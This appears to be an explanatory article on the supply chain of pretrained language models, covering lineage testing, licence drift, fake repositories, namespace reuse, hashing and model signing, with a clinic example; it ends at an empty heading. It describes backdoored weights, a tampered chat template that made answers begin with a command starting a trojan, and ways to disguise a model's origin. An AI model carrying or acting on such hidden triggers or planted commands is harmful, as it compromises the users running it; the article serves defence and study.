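# Matching an AI model's use to its origin, its software packages, its domain and the breadth of its deployment

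## What an adopter takes on with a pretrained model

A pretrained model is an AI model that one party has trained and others use. Most organisations lack the data, computing power and specialist staff to train a large language model, so they download a finished one or rent access to it. A downloaded model is mainly a file of weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine what the model does. A model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. Most people get these from a model hub, a public site for sharing models. The largest hub is Hugging Face. The technology analyst firm theCUBE Research put the number of public model repositories at 2.96 million in August 2026, up from 2.43 million that January.

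Many pretrained models are derived from other models rather than released directly by the laboratory that paid for the expensive training. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, mapped the 1.82 million models on Hugging Face in June 2025 and found 540,838 whose pages named another model as their parent. An adopter who downloads one of these takes on the work and the mistakes of several successive developers, most of whom it will never deal with.

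### From training to use

In pretraining, a developer gathers a very large body of text and adjusts the model's weights until it predicts each next piece of text well. Others may then train the model further, combine it with another, compress it and publish the result. At each step, someone can make a mistake or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present, such as an odd phrase in the input.

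| Step | Who acts | Possible error | Possible tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The original developer, and indirectly everyone whose text it collects | Gaps in a language or subject | Planting text that produces hidden behaviour |
| Fine-tuning | A company, university or hobbyist | Loss of safeguards or of skills outside the new task | Training in a backdoor |
| Merging | Often an individual | Carrying over one parent's weakness | Supplying a parent with a backdoor |
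| Quantization | A community account, or the adopter | Loss of accuracy | Altering the weights or the instructions stored with them |
| Upload | The account holder | Missing or wrong documentation | Posing as a known publisher |
| Download | The hub's staff and the adopter | Fetching the wrong version | Swapping the file on the server |
| Loading | The authors of the software, and the adopter | Settings that change the output | Code that runs when the model opens |

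Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a purpose, such as medical conversations. A base model is any model from which someone makes another by further training, merging or compression. Fine-tuning accounts for 79% of the derived models that Chen and colleagues found, and it can change a model in ways the fine-tuner didn't intend. They compared 19 fully fine-tuned models with their base models and measured how often prompt injection, in which text inside an input acts like an instruction from the model's operator, succeeded against each. The success rate rose by a median of 22 percentage points after fine-tuning. In 16 other pairs, where the fine-tuner had trained only a small add-on and left the original weights unchanged, the median change was zero.

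Merging combines the weights of two or more models arithmetically, with no further training. It is rarer, at 2% of derived models, and its effects are harder to predict. On each risk, the eight merges that Chen and colleagues tested tended to match either their best parent or their worst, and seldom scored near the parents' average. Eight cases are too few to establish a general rule, but they show that a good test result for one parent does not guarantee a good result for the merge.

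A quantized copy stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper machines. Seven billion weights take about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 3.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. Chen and colleagues tested copies of four models at 8, 4 and 2 bits. The 8-bit and 4-bit copies mostly carried risks similar to the originals', but invented content generally became more common at lower bit-widths, especially in two models with fewer than two billion weights. Copies with the same model name and bit-width can also behave differently depending on who made them. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) compared two builds of the same one-billion-weight Llama model from different providers. Even at 16 bits, before any quantization, only 63 of 429 definitions were identical between the two builds.

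People outside the big companies do much of this intermediate work. Hugging Face (2026) reported that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025. It also reported that individuals and small collectives who quantize and adapt models now steer much of what ordinary users can run. By that summer, Unsloth, a community account that publishes quantized builds, was the hub's third-largest source of derived models, according to a later Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research.

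Whoever uploads a model also writes its model card, the page that describes it. Chen and colleagues checked 378 popular text-generation models and found no performance figures on 83% of the cards and no licence on 28%. Cards are also easy to fake. In May 2026 an impostor copied one of OpenAI's almost word for word, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI*. A model's files can also change while its name stays the same. Over 17 weeks in 2025, the owners of about 8% of models made substantive changes after release, and only 0.1% of repositories used the field that points users to a newer version.

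An adopter needs software packages to run the weights. A package is a published unit of software, and its dependencies are the other packages it needs in order to run. The central package is usually an inference engine, which reads the weights and generates the output. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) held the weights, prompts, settings and hardware constant and changed only the engine. One seven-billion-weight reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems under the reference software and 61.9% under Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. That was the largest gap in the main experiments, but on a different model of graphics chip the engines' scores differed by up to 17.2 points. For a bigger model on the same problems, all the engines scored within a tenth of a point of each other. An adopter cannot tell beforehand whether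 the choice of engine will make a large difference. Loading a model also brings security risks. In July 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* described flaws that let a crafted repository run its own code through a widely used library.

A rented model still has to be loaded, but the provider does it instead of the adopter. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 hosted services offering the same open-weight model, gpt-oss-120B, and found them 4.8 points apart on a composite measure of quality.

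The steps can repeat. Chen and colleagues counted about a million chains of derivation, with an average length of six and a maximum of 40. Chains overlap, and a few large families supply many of them, so a typical download may have fewer than six ancestors. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, followed one sentiment classifier that a scanner had flagged because opening its file could run arbitrary code. They found references to it in 449 code repositories and 82 hosted applications. Other people had fine-tuned it into 24 further models, only four of which had moved to a safer file format. In the recurring code patterns around flagged models, Nguyen and colleagues found no sign that developers checked a model's origin before loading it.

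### Authentic, traceable and good

Four properties of a model are easy to confuse, but a model can be satisfactory in any one of them and not in another. Provenance is the documented origin and history of a model, dataset or package: who made it, from what, and how it reached the user. Lineage is the part of a model's provenance that covers which earlier models its weights derive from. Integrity means that a file has not changed since its publisher released it. Performance is how well a model does a given task on given inputs.

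A model that nobody has tried on patients' messages may be useless in a clinic, even if it comes unaltered from a famous laboratory and its provenance and integrity are in order. Nor do provenance and integrity settle how well a model performs on a single task, since Pape and colleagues measured different mathematics scores when the same weights ran under different engines.

The Russian article *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026) reports the opposite case, from November 2026. A security specialist named Düzgün searched 3.27 million public repositories and found five malicious ones, with 2,428 downloads in total. In the campaign Düzgün studied most closely, the attackers had added a Windows program to a model file, after the weights, in a part that the software for running models does not read. They had also changed the stored template that shapes each conversation,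 so that every answer began with a command that would extract and start the program. The rest of the answer was normal, so the model could have passed a benchmark that scored only the answers. Five in 3.27 million is a low rate, but the scan could have missed kinds of tampering it was not designed to detect.

Integrity is easy to overrate because it means only that a file matches what its publisher released. Someone who downloaded one of those five models got exactly the file its uploader had released, so a check against the uploader's own fingerprint of the file would have succeeded, whether or not the model was safe.

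A model card can correctly name the model's parent and still omit the rest of its provenance. When the cards that Chen and colleagues sampled named a parent, they were right 97% of the time, but 77% of the cards that should have cited training data did not. Lineage can also be missing when the file is otherwise intact, and about a third of the derived models in the sample declared no parent. Attestations and bills of materials can fill such gaps, though neither measures how well the model does its job. An attestation is a signed statement about how a file was produced, for example which build system made it from which source. A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components; an SBOM lists software, and an AIBOM also lists models and datasets.

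### Thompson's compiler and the first study of model hubs

The problem of trusting something that others built is older than machine learning. *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023) recounts that Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, made it the subject of a Turing Award lecture in October 1983, before the term "supply chain security" was in use. The version printed the next year, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), describes an attack through a compiler, the program that turns readable source code into a program a machine can run. Thompson altered a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would have noticed the change, so Thompson added a second alteration, which recognised when the compiler was compiling a new copy of itself and inserted both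 alterations again. After one round, Thompson could delete every trace from the source code, and each later compiler built with the altered one would still contain both alterations. Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," and credited the idea for the attack to an earlier Air Force critique of another operating system, Multics.

A reviewer can check even less of a pretrained model, since its weights have no source text to read line by line and few adopters could afford to train it again for comparison. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2022) examined eight model hubs in *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks in the Pre-trained Model Supply Chain*, when Hugging Face had 60,904 models. They describe their work as the first study of these hubs, as earlier research had dealt with the software frameworks for machine learning. *On the (In)Security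 of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) likewise places it at the start of a series by the same group. Jiang and colleagues sorted the hubs by who may contribute: anyone at an open hub, outsiders whose models pass staff review at a gated hub, and only the owner's staff at a commercial hub. Review lowers the risk from a malicious stranger, but an insider who can edit the stored files is a danger at all three types.

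The researchers also checked the documentation of 239 Hugging Face models for three common tasks. Of these, 148 made accuracy claims that could be tested, and the researchers could not reproduce many of them. Some claims were off by more than five percentage points, including claims for models from large technology companies. Such a discrepancy may come from careless documentation or from tampering, so where careless documentation is common, a discrepancy is no longer a useful warning of tampering.

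### Four questions for 20 clinics

A hypothetical group of 20 clinics wants a model to flag urgent messages from patients. The group receives 10,000 messages a day, or 500 per clinic. Of these, 2% are urgent, which is 200 a day across the group and 10 per clinic. The group has found a downloadable quantized copy of a fine-tuned open-weight model. At least three parties may have shaped it: the original developer, the fine-tuner and whoever made the copy. The inference engine's developers will also affect its output.

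The clinics have four questions to answer:

1. Who made the model?
2. What software comes with it?
3. In which domain has someone shown that it works? The domain of use is the tasks, people, inputs and conditions for which an organisation uses a model or has tested it. The best evidence includes external validation, which means testing on data from places or people that played no part in building the model.
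4. How widely may the clinics use it? Breadth of deployment is how many people, sites and decisions a model reaches, and how far it acts without human review.

Handing each question to a different department and collecting four separate answers does not work, because each answer changes how much the others matter.

A model's origin limits what testing can establish. Suppose the clinics try the model on 10,000 old messages and it does well. This shows them how it handles messages of that kind. But if someone has hidden a backdoor in it, the trigger is probably a phrase that no ordinary patient writes, and the score tells them almost nothing about how the model will respond to that phrase. Gaps in the record can make scores misleading even when nobody has tampered with the model. If nobody knows what text it was trained on, that text may have included a public test set, and a high score on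 that set may reflect memory more than skill. Knowing more about who handled the model and what they used narrows the possibilities that testing leaves open.

The software question also bears on the domain question, because a published result for the original model under another engine is evidence about a different system from the one the clinics will run. *Saying, Not Knowing* concludes that users must validate the particular file, and the results of Pape and colleagues extend this conclusion to the file together with its engine.

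Wider deployment multiplies the errors that testing missed. A model that overlooks 5% of urgent messages misses one every two days in a single clinic and ten a day across the group. Rare failures are worse, because a small trial will probably not reveal them. Suppose the model always misses one kind of urgent message, which makes up one in every thousand urgent messages. One clinic running a four-week trial sees about 280 urgent messages and has roughly a one-in-four chance of seeing even one of that kind. The full group would see one every five days on average. Because all 20 clinics run the same file, they also get the same mistakes, whereas 20 nurses reading messages separately would tend to make different ones. If one clinic uses the flags only to reorder a queue that a nurse reads promptly and in full, it can accept weaker evidence than a group that lets unflagged messages wait.

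The clinics therefore start with the file by tracing what the model derives from, checking that the files match what the publisher released, and opening them in a way that cannot run hostile code. Next they choose the packages around the model and fix their versions, test the weights for hidden behaviour, and weigh who made the model and under which government. They combine these findings into one judgement of supply-chain risk, which may already rule out some uses. They wait until then to pay clinicians to label messages and establish where the model works, because a test on a file they later reject is wasted. They use the results to work out how much evidence 20 clinics would need, and they widen the deployment in stages, ready to narrow it again. If they replace the file or the engine, they repeat the checks that the change affects.

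## Finding out what a model was built from

The easiest evidence of a model's lineage to find is what its publishers wrote about it. On Hugging Face, the uploader supplies a model card, a licence and a metadata field for naming the base model. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) points out that the base-model field is optional and that nobody verifies it, and cites a measurement that over 60% of the hub's models document no parent. Some of those models were trained from scratch and have no parent, but many are derived models whose uploaders didn't name one.

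An adopter can trace a model's origin by reading the card of a quantized copy, then the card of the fine-tuned model it was made from, then the card of the original. For each model, the adopter should note who published it, which version they started from, what data they added and which licence they attached. If any of this is missing, it is worth asking the uploader. Even complete cards don't prove where a model came from, because they are easy to fake.

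### Licences that disappear along the chain

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Supply Chain Galaxy*, ran eight automatic licence checks on 908,449 Hugging Face models that had a declared parent or descendant, and found at least one compliance risk in 55.46% of them. They present these flags as indications of risk, not as legal findings. Most of the flags concern paperwork. For 50.6% of the models, the licence information was missing, unknown or inconsistent with other details such as the model's name. The 13.2% of models that had lost a restrictive term from further up the chain are more worrying. In a typical case, a model is built on Meta's Llama 3, whose licence carries restrictions, but its uploader labels it Apache-2.0, a licence that permits almost any use. The study relied on declared links, so it could not count models whose uploaders hid the parent.

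The losses depend on how the new model was made. The first row below covers adapters, small add-ons that leave the original weights unchanged.

| Type of derived model | Parents with no licence | Derived models with no licence | Links where a permissive licence replaces a restrictive one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 4.49% | 56.67% | 1.59% |
| Fine-tuned model | 10.22% | 25.92% | 8.05% |
| Merge | 35.86% | 62.50% | 3.03% |
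| Quantized copy | 21.96% | 29.73% | 4.06% |

Fine-tuners replace restrictive licences most often. Han and colleagues suspect that people who have spent heavily on further training come to believe they have made an independent work. Checking only a model's immediate parents is not enough. One Llama 3 merge in the study lists three parents but has 19 ancestors, and at least one of those ancestors has a licence that forbids commercial use.

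### Cursor's undisclosed base model

A company can also leave the base model out of its announcement. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, did this when it launched its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026. According to VentureBeat, a developer known as Fynn identified the base within hours by routing the tool's traffic through a debug proxy, a program that displays the messages passing between an application and its server. Fynn found a model identifier containing "kimi-k2p5-rl". Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) credits the discovery to Kimi employees instead.

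An identifier is weak evidence by itself, since an operator can give a model any name, but Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. A co-founder, Aman Sanger, called the omission "a miss", and another executive said that about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) names Kimi K2.5 and explains that the company chose it after comparing candidates on coding knowledge, how well they predicted Cursor's own code, and how efficiently they ran. Willison (2026) reproduces a statement from Moonshot that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership with a hosting company, Fireworks AI. VentureBeat questioned whether the launch met the attribution terms of Kimi's licence.

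Cursor's customers had no weights to examine. Fynn succeeded partly by luck, because the previous Composer model had blocked this kind of interception and Cursor soon blocked it again. An organisation that rents a model should therefore ask the provider to name the base model in writing and to give notice when it changes. Some customers will want to look up the base model's known faults. Others will care because it is Chinese, a concern that needs its own assessment.

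### The Pangu dispute

When a developer denies that its model was built from another and both models' weights are public, outsiders can compare the weights. The Chinese technology company Huawei released a model named Pangu Pro MoE on 30 June 2025. Four days later Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), writing as HonestAGI, argued in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They examined the four attention matrices in each layer, the blocks of weights that govern how a model relates each word to the others. For each type of matrix, they calculated the standard deviation of the weights in every layer, then measured how closely the two models' values rose and fell together from the first layer to the last. The four correlations ranged from 0.867 to 0.973 and averaged 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match.

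A correlation of 0.927 means little without scores from unrelated models for comparison. Bin Adil and Aamir recall that people argued about the number for days before someone made that comparison. Yoon and colleagues compared twelve models, and most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7, which makes 0.927 look unusual. They also checked models with a documented parent, including one that Alibaba had converted from a smaller Qwen model by the method they suspected Huawei of using, and the curves stayed close. However, some pairs within the Qwen family reached 0.9, so similar training methods may account for much of a high score. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026), in *Who Built This Model?*, tried the same measure on a broader collection of models. Models that shared a base scored high, as they should, but the scores of independently trained models overlapped with those of different-sized models from a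 single series.

Huawei denied the charge, and The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025) quotes its laboratory as saying that the model was not based on further training of another manufacturer's model. zhangxinyue (2025) reported for TMTPost that critics also pointed to an Alibaba copyright notice left in Huawei's code. Huawei replied that it had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*. The notice is good evidence that Huawei borrowed code, but poor evidence that it borrowed weights. HonestAGI's analysis then disappeared from GitHub and no neutral party repeated it, so the correlation remains suggestive and the dispute unsettled.

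### A test that needs only queries

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, built the comparison with unrelated models into the test itself. Their method needs no access to the weights, only the ability to send a model prompts and read its answers. It rests on the observation that a fine-tuned model usually goes on giving many of the same answers as its parent. To find out whether model *g* derives from model *f*, a tester takes these steps:

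1. Draw *T* short random prompts, avoiding any with an obvious continuation. Almost every model would follow "To be or not to" with "be", so agreement there is uninformative.
2. Give every prompt to both models and record the single most likely next token, which is a word or a piece of one.
3. Calculate the agreement rate μ, the share of prompts on which the two tokens match:

   μ = (1/*T*) × Σ 1[*f*(*x*ⱼ) = *g*(*x*ⱼ)]

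The sum runs over all the prompts *x*ⱼ, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
4. Choose *m* control models that do the same kind of work as *f* but cannot be ancestors of *g*, and calculate each one's agreement rate μᵢ with *g*.
5. For each control, test whether μ exceeds μᵢ by more than chance variation in the prompts could explain. Conclude that *g* derives from *f* only if μ passes this test for every control.

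The last step involves several tests, and each extra test adds to the risk of a false alarm. Nikolić and colleagues keep the overall risk at 5% with the Holm–Bonferroni method. Each test gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if there were really none. The tester sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in turn with 0.05/*m*, 0.05/(*m* − 1) and so on, up to 0.05 for the largest. Every p-value must be no larger than its threshold.

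Suppose a tester uses 1,000 prompts and ten controls. The suspect agrees with its supposed parent on 620 prompts and with the closest control on 480. These rates, 0.62 and 0.48, average 0.55, so the standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 / 1,000), or about 0.022. The gap of 0.14 is 6.3 standard errors, which gives a p-value below one in a billion. The other nine controls agree with the suspect even less often, so their p-values are smaller, and all ten are below even the strictest threshold of 0.005. The tester concludes that the suspect derives from the supposed parent.

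If the closest control had agreed on 590 prompts, the gap would be 1.4 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.085, and the tester could not conclude anything. If the same rates held over 3,000 prompts, the p-value would fall to about 0.009, below the 0.05 limit for the largest p-value. The tester would then conclude that the suspect derives from the supposed parent, provided the other nine controls agreed clearly less often. More prompts make smaller differences detectable, but a small difference may come from similar training data rather than descent.

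Nikolić and colleagues saw this trade-off when they tested the method on two collections totaling over 600 Hugging Face models, with between 30 million and 4 billion weights each. In the harder version of the task, the tester had to pick the parent from all the candidates. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95% of positive verdicts were right (precision), and the test found 80 to 90% of real derivations (recall). On the more varied collection, increasing the number of prompts from 500 to 2,000 raised recall from 56% to 77% but lowered precision from 95% to 92%. When the researchers named one suspected parent in advance, precision was close to 100%.

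These figures depend heavily on the controls. With only four controls chosen at random, precision fell to 55% in the collection of general-purpose models and below 10% in the varied one. General-purpose models make poor controls for a specialised model. Any two coding models, for example, will agree more with each other than with a general-purpose one, so they look related even if they are not. Controls with an undisclosed descent from the suspected parent hide a real link. The method is untested on models with more than 4 billion weights, which include many that an organisation would want to use.

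### Tests on the weights

An adopter that can download a model has more to work with than its answers. modelDNA, which Bin Adil and Aamir released in July 2026, compares a suspect with a database of 37 base models. For a model with seven billion weights it reads 100 to 300 megabytes of a file of about 15 gigabytes, and it takes about two minutes without a graphics chip. It collects four kinds of measurement:

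- the layer-by-layer standard deviations that featured in the Pangu dispute;
- the short lists of numbers that rescale or shift signals between layers;
- blocks of individual weights from fixed positions in the large matrices;
- the largest singular values of some matrices, which describe how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs and stay the same if someone rotates or reorders it.

The blocks of individual weights give the most direct comparison. Their positions depend only on a matrix's role, layer and size, so the tool samples two models of the same shape in the same places. It then calculates the cosine similarity of the two samples, which is close to 1 for a copy and close to 0 for an unrelated model.

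The tool combines the four measurements into a probability using logistic regression, a standard statistical formula. When a measurement is unavailable, the tool substitutes the average for unrelated pairs, which pulls the result towards "no link". It reports a match only at a probability of 0.90 or more. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it labels the evidence suggestive and gives no verdict.

Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on 15 models whose publishers had documented the parent model each was built from. They set two aside in advance as cases the tool could not yet handle. For each of the other 13, it picked the right parent from eight candidates, and it made no false match in 107 comparisons with wrong parents. The lowest score for a true parent was 0.94, and the highest for a wrong one was 0.66.

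The result was perfect, but with so few models tested, the true error rates could still be considerable. If the 107 comparisons that produced no false matches were independent, the true false-match rate could be as high as 2.8% at 95% confidence, and 13 successes out of 13 are compatible with a detection rate as low as 79%. The uncertainty is greater than these figures suggest, because the same few models recur throughout the 107 comparisons. Suppose an organisation screens 1,000 models, 50 of which derive from a faulty base. If the tool caught all 50 and wrongly flagged 2.8% of the rest, 27 of its 77 flags would be false. Bin Adil and Aamir read the result as "no errors at this scale". They also fitted the probability formula to artificial examples, so a score of 0.95 does not reliably mean a 95% chance.

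modelDNA can also estimate the recipe of a merge. Since merging is mostly weighted averaging, the sampled weights of a merged model are roughly the same weighted average of its parents' samples, and the tool solves for the proportions. For one merge whose author had published shares of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. The user has to supply the list of possible parents, and if the true parent is not on it, the proportions describe more distant ancestry instead.

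*Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) presents a method for a harder case, in which someone has rearranged a stolen model to hide its origin. Anyone can reorder a network's internal units, or scale up one set of weights and scale down the next to compensate, without changing what the model computes. On four well-known model families, reordering reduced the signal from a plain cosine comparison by over 93%. The method multiplies together the matrices at the two ends of each block of the network, which cancels such changes. It then subtracts a component that all trained models of this design share and compares what is left. Against Llama 2, two close descendants scored above 0.99, and a third, Code Llama, scored 0.336 after extensive further training. Seven independently trained models with nearly the same architecture all scored below 0.001. The gap is large, but with only seven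 unrelated models for calibration, the formal guarantee is only that the chance of a false match is at most one in eight. The method also requires two models of the same depth and width, and it cannot show which came first.

*TokenPrint* (Wu, Zhao and Chen, 2026) gave 250 fixed prompts to 32 models and compared their 20 most likely next tokens. Fine-tuned models overlapped with their bases by 0.39 on average, against 0.22 for models with no known relationship. However, three pairs with the same training data and no shared weights overlapped by 0.48. For five models with a documented base, the method always ranked that base among the top two candidates but put it first only once. Outputs can narrow the search to a family, but comparing weights is the better way to identify the parent.

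### Distillation, disguise and false accusations

None of the weight tests can detect distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate another's outputs, because a student that starts from fresh weights has none of its teacher's. In Thakur and Khoury's experiments with small language models, such students scored 0.002, no higher than unrelated models. Output tests are not a proven substitute, so an adopter still has to rely on the developer to disclose distillation. The five models that Wu and colleagues traced were distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but the method tested for the other published models that the five had started from, not for DeepSeek-R1.

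A developer may be able to disguise a model's origin, but the model will probably perform worse. Nikolić and colleagues assume that the developer is not trying to evade the test, and Bin Adil and Aamir exclude anyone willing to retrain on a large scale. Thakur and Khoury attacked their own method on small networks. Pushing a descendant's score down to the threshold made the network 1.5% worse at its task, and pushing it reliably below the threshold made it 12% worse. A thief might well accept the smaller loss, so a match is stronger evidence than a failure to find one.

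A false match can do serious harm, since it may start a lawsuit or force a company to withdraw a sound model. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore set a high threshold and describe a match as "statistically consistent with derivation". An adopter choosing a model can act on weaker evidence, because wrongly suspecting a link leads only to an unnecessary email to the publisher, while missing one may mean running a model with faults it could have looked up. A score of 0.7 is enough to justify asking the publisher about a link, but not to justify a public accusation.

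### The clinics' copy

The 20 clinics start by reading the model cards for the quantized copy, the fine-tuned model it came from, and the base model. They record each model's licence and read the base model's licence in full, because the copy's label may have dropped a restriction on commercial or medical use. If the fine-tuner does not describe the training data, the clinics ask the fine-tuner what it was.

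They then test the claimed base. modelDNA can read GGUF, a common file format for quantized copies, and a 4-bit copy of the Mistral-7B model scored a cosine of 0.998 against its original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. At 4 bits, rounding changes the weights about as much as light fine-tuning does, so the test can confirm the base but not that the copy came from the particular fine-tuned model on the card. If the fine-tuner has published the full weights, the clinics can avoid this by making their own quantized copy, which also gives them one fewer unknown party to trust.

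If the tool gives no verdict, the clinics can run the query test on their own machine. With ten controls, 1,000 prompts require 12,000 single-token answers, which take little compute. The controls should include medical models built on other bases, since Nikolić and colleagues warn that independent medical models may agree closely just because they share a subject.

If the tests match the model to the base named on its card, the clinics can look up who made that base and what faults have been reported in it, including any backdoor that may have survived fine-tuning. A confident match with a different base contradicts the card, and the clinics should reject the model unless the publisher can explain the difference. They should also reject the model if the card names no base, the publisher does not answer and the tests find no match, because they would have no way to learn what it inherited.

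## Checking that the files are the ones the publisher released

An organisation that has chosen a model can still get the wrong files. Five steps reduce that risk, and each misses some problems that the others catch.

| Step | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the publisher's account | A look-alike account | A thief using the real account |
| Pin an exact revision | Later changes, and a new owner of an old name | Faults already in that revision |
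| Compare hashes | Changes since someone recorded the hash | A false hash published with a false file |
| Verify a signature against an expected identity | Files that the expected signer never signed | A dishonest, careless or hacked signer |
| Keep an internal copy | Deletion or replacement on the hub | Tampering inside the organisation |

### Look-alike accounts

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that removes personal details from text. Its real address on Hugging Face is openai/privacy-filter, according to The Hacker News (2026). In May, a fake repository at Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied its model card. HiddenLayer, the security company that discovered the fake, describes it in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The fake card linked to OpenAI's genuine documentation and differed from the original only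 in telling users to run a file from the repository. On Windows, that file fetched a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

The fake reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes. HiddenLayer considers these numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names in one of two formulaic patterns, such as a first name and a last name followed by three digits. The download count is therefore a poor measure of how many people ran the malware, and popularity is poor evidence that a repository is genuine. HiddenLayer also found nearly the same malicious code in six repositories under another account, five of which had names advertising quantized copies in the GGUF format.

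The safest way to reach a repository is through a link on the publisher's website. The maker of a quantized copy may be a hobbyist with no website, in which case the best substitute is a link to the copy from the original developer's or fine-tuner's page.

### Abandoned names and pinned revisions

An account name that once belonged to a model's publisher may now belong to someone else. Saraf and Balassiano, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described this problem in *Model Namespace Reuse* (2025). Software usually fetches a model from Hugging Face by its account name and model name. When an owner deleted an account, anyone could register its name and upload a different model under the old model's name.

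If the owner deletes the account, downloads fail and users notice. A transfer is more dangerous. When an owner moves a model to a new account, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so nobody has to update their software. If the owner later deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, requests to the old address go to the attacker's model instead, and users have had no failed downloads to warn them.

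Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud services that offered Hugging Face models, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. On each, they found listed models whose original accounts no longer existed, registered one of the account names and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to them. When they deployed the model, they gained access to the environment running it. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to reusable account names. Google has since begun scanning daily for such models and blocking their deployment, but Saraf and Balassiano wrote in September 2025 that the underlying problem remained.

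One recommended precaution is to pin each model to a specific revision. Every saved state of a repository has a long identifier calculated from its contents and history. If software requests that identifier as well as the name, a new owner of the name cannot in practice supply different files under it, and the download should fail instead. This protection requires the full identifier, because a repository's owner can move a label such as "main" to different files at any time.

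Pinning doesn't control anything that the files fetch from elsewhere. The fake Privacy Filter took its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change what it did without changing the repository.

### Comparing hashes

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit fingerprint whatever the file's size. Changing even one bit of the file produces a very different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. An adopter computes the hash of the downloaded file and compares it with the publisher's.

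The comparison is only as reliable as the source of the publisher's hash. Someone who has broken into an account and replaced a file can usually replace the hash beside it too, so a hash from a separate source, such as the publisher's website or a record made at an earlier download, is more useful.

Checking a file once is not enough, because someone inside the organisation may alter it later. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, cite an intern who sabotaged models inside ByteDance, and argue for checking a model every time it loads. They report that this takes up to 26 seconds on an ordinary processor for a model with 1.6 billion weights. Their system hashes the model on the graphics chip instead, and was up to 269 times faster than their baseline. The speed matters to a service that constantly starts new copies of a model, but an organisation that restarts its model once a day can wait for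 the slower check.

### What a signature adds

A hash identifies a file, and a digital signature connects that hash to a signer. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) argue in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* that open models need this protection because attackers have already exploited weaknesses in how people share them, including by replacing a model with something malicious. In slides, Meiklejohn and colleagues also mark eight points where ordinary software can be attacked, from an unauthorised change to the source code to a compromised package registry. They then map the same points onto models, with training in place of the step that builds a program from source. The comparison works well for distribution from publisher to user, where a model is a file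 like any other, but less well for training, which users can rarely afford to repeat.

The main standard for signing models is the OpenSSF Model Signing specification, or OMS, from the Open Source Security Foundation. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that the signature file contains a manifest, which lists every file in the release with its hash, and one signature covering the whole manifest. The signature file is separate, so the publisher doesn't have to alter the model. To verify a release, an adopter takes these steps:

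1. Decide whose signature to accept.
2. Check that the signature on the manifest is valid and belongs to that signer.
3. Compute the hash of each file on disk.
4. Compare each hash with the manifest, and reject the release if any differs.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, also makes deciding whom to trust the first step. Anyone can sign a file. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter could have validly signed every part of it, and verification would have failed only if the user checked whether the signer was OpenAI.

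The manifest should cover more than the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) examines the common practice of signing only some of the files, which lets an attacker change the templates and settings that shape the model's behaviour. Signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would block that attack, but publishers on open hubs rarely do this. A GGUF file holds its chat template and weights together, so a hash of the file covers both.

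Anyone who steals a private key can sign malicious files in the owner's name, so Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids keys that last for years. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, a developer or an automated training job first proves its identity through an existing login. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties this identity to a signing key and stays valid just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a public log, which lets users verify the signature after the certificate has expired.

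A company can watch the log for signatures made in its name, which makes it hard for a rogue employee to release a model secretly. Google, which recommends Sigstore as the default method, adds that a shared public record prevents an attacker from showing different versions to different users. But the log doesn't block a bad signature, so somebody has to read it and report the problem.

### What a valid signature leaves open

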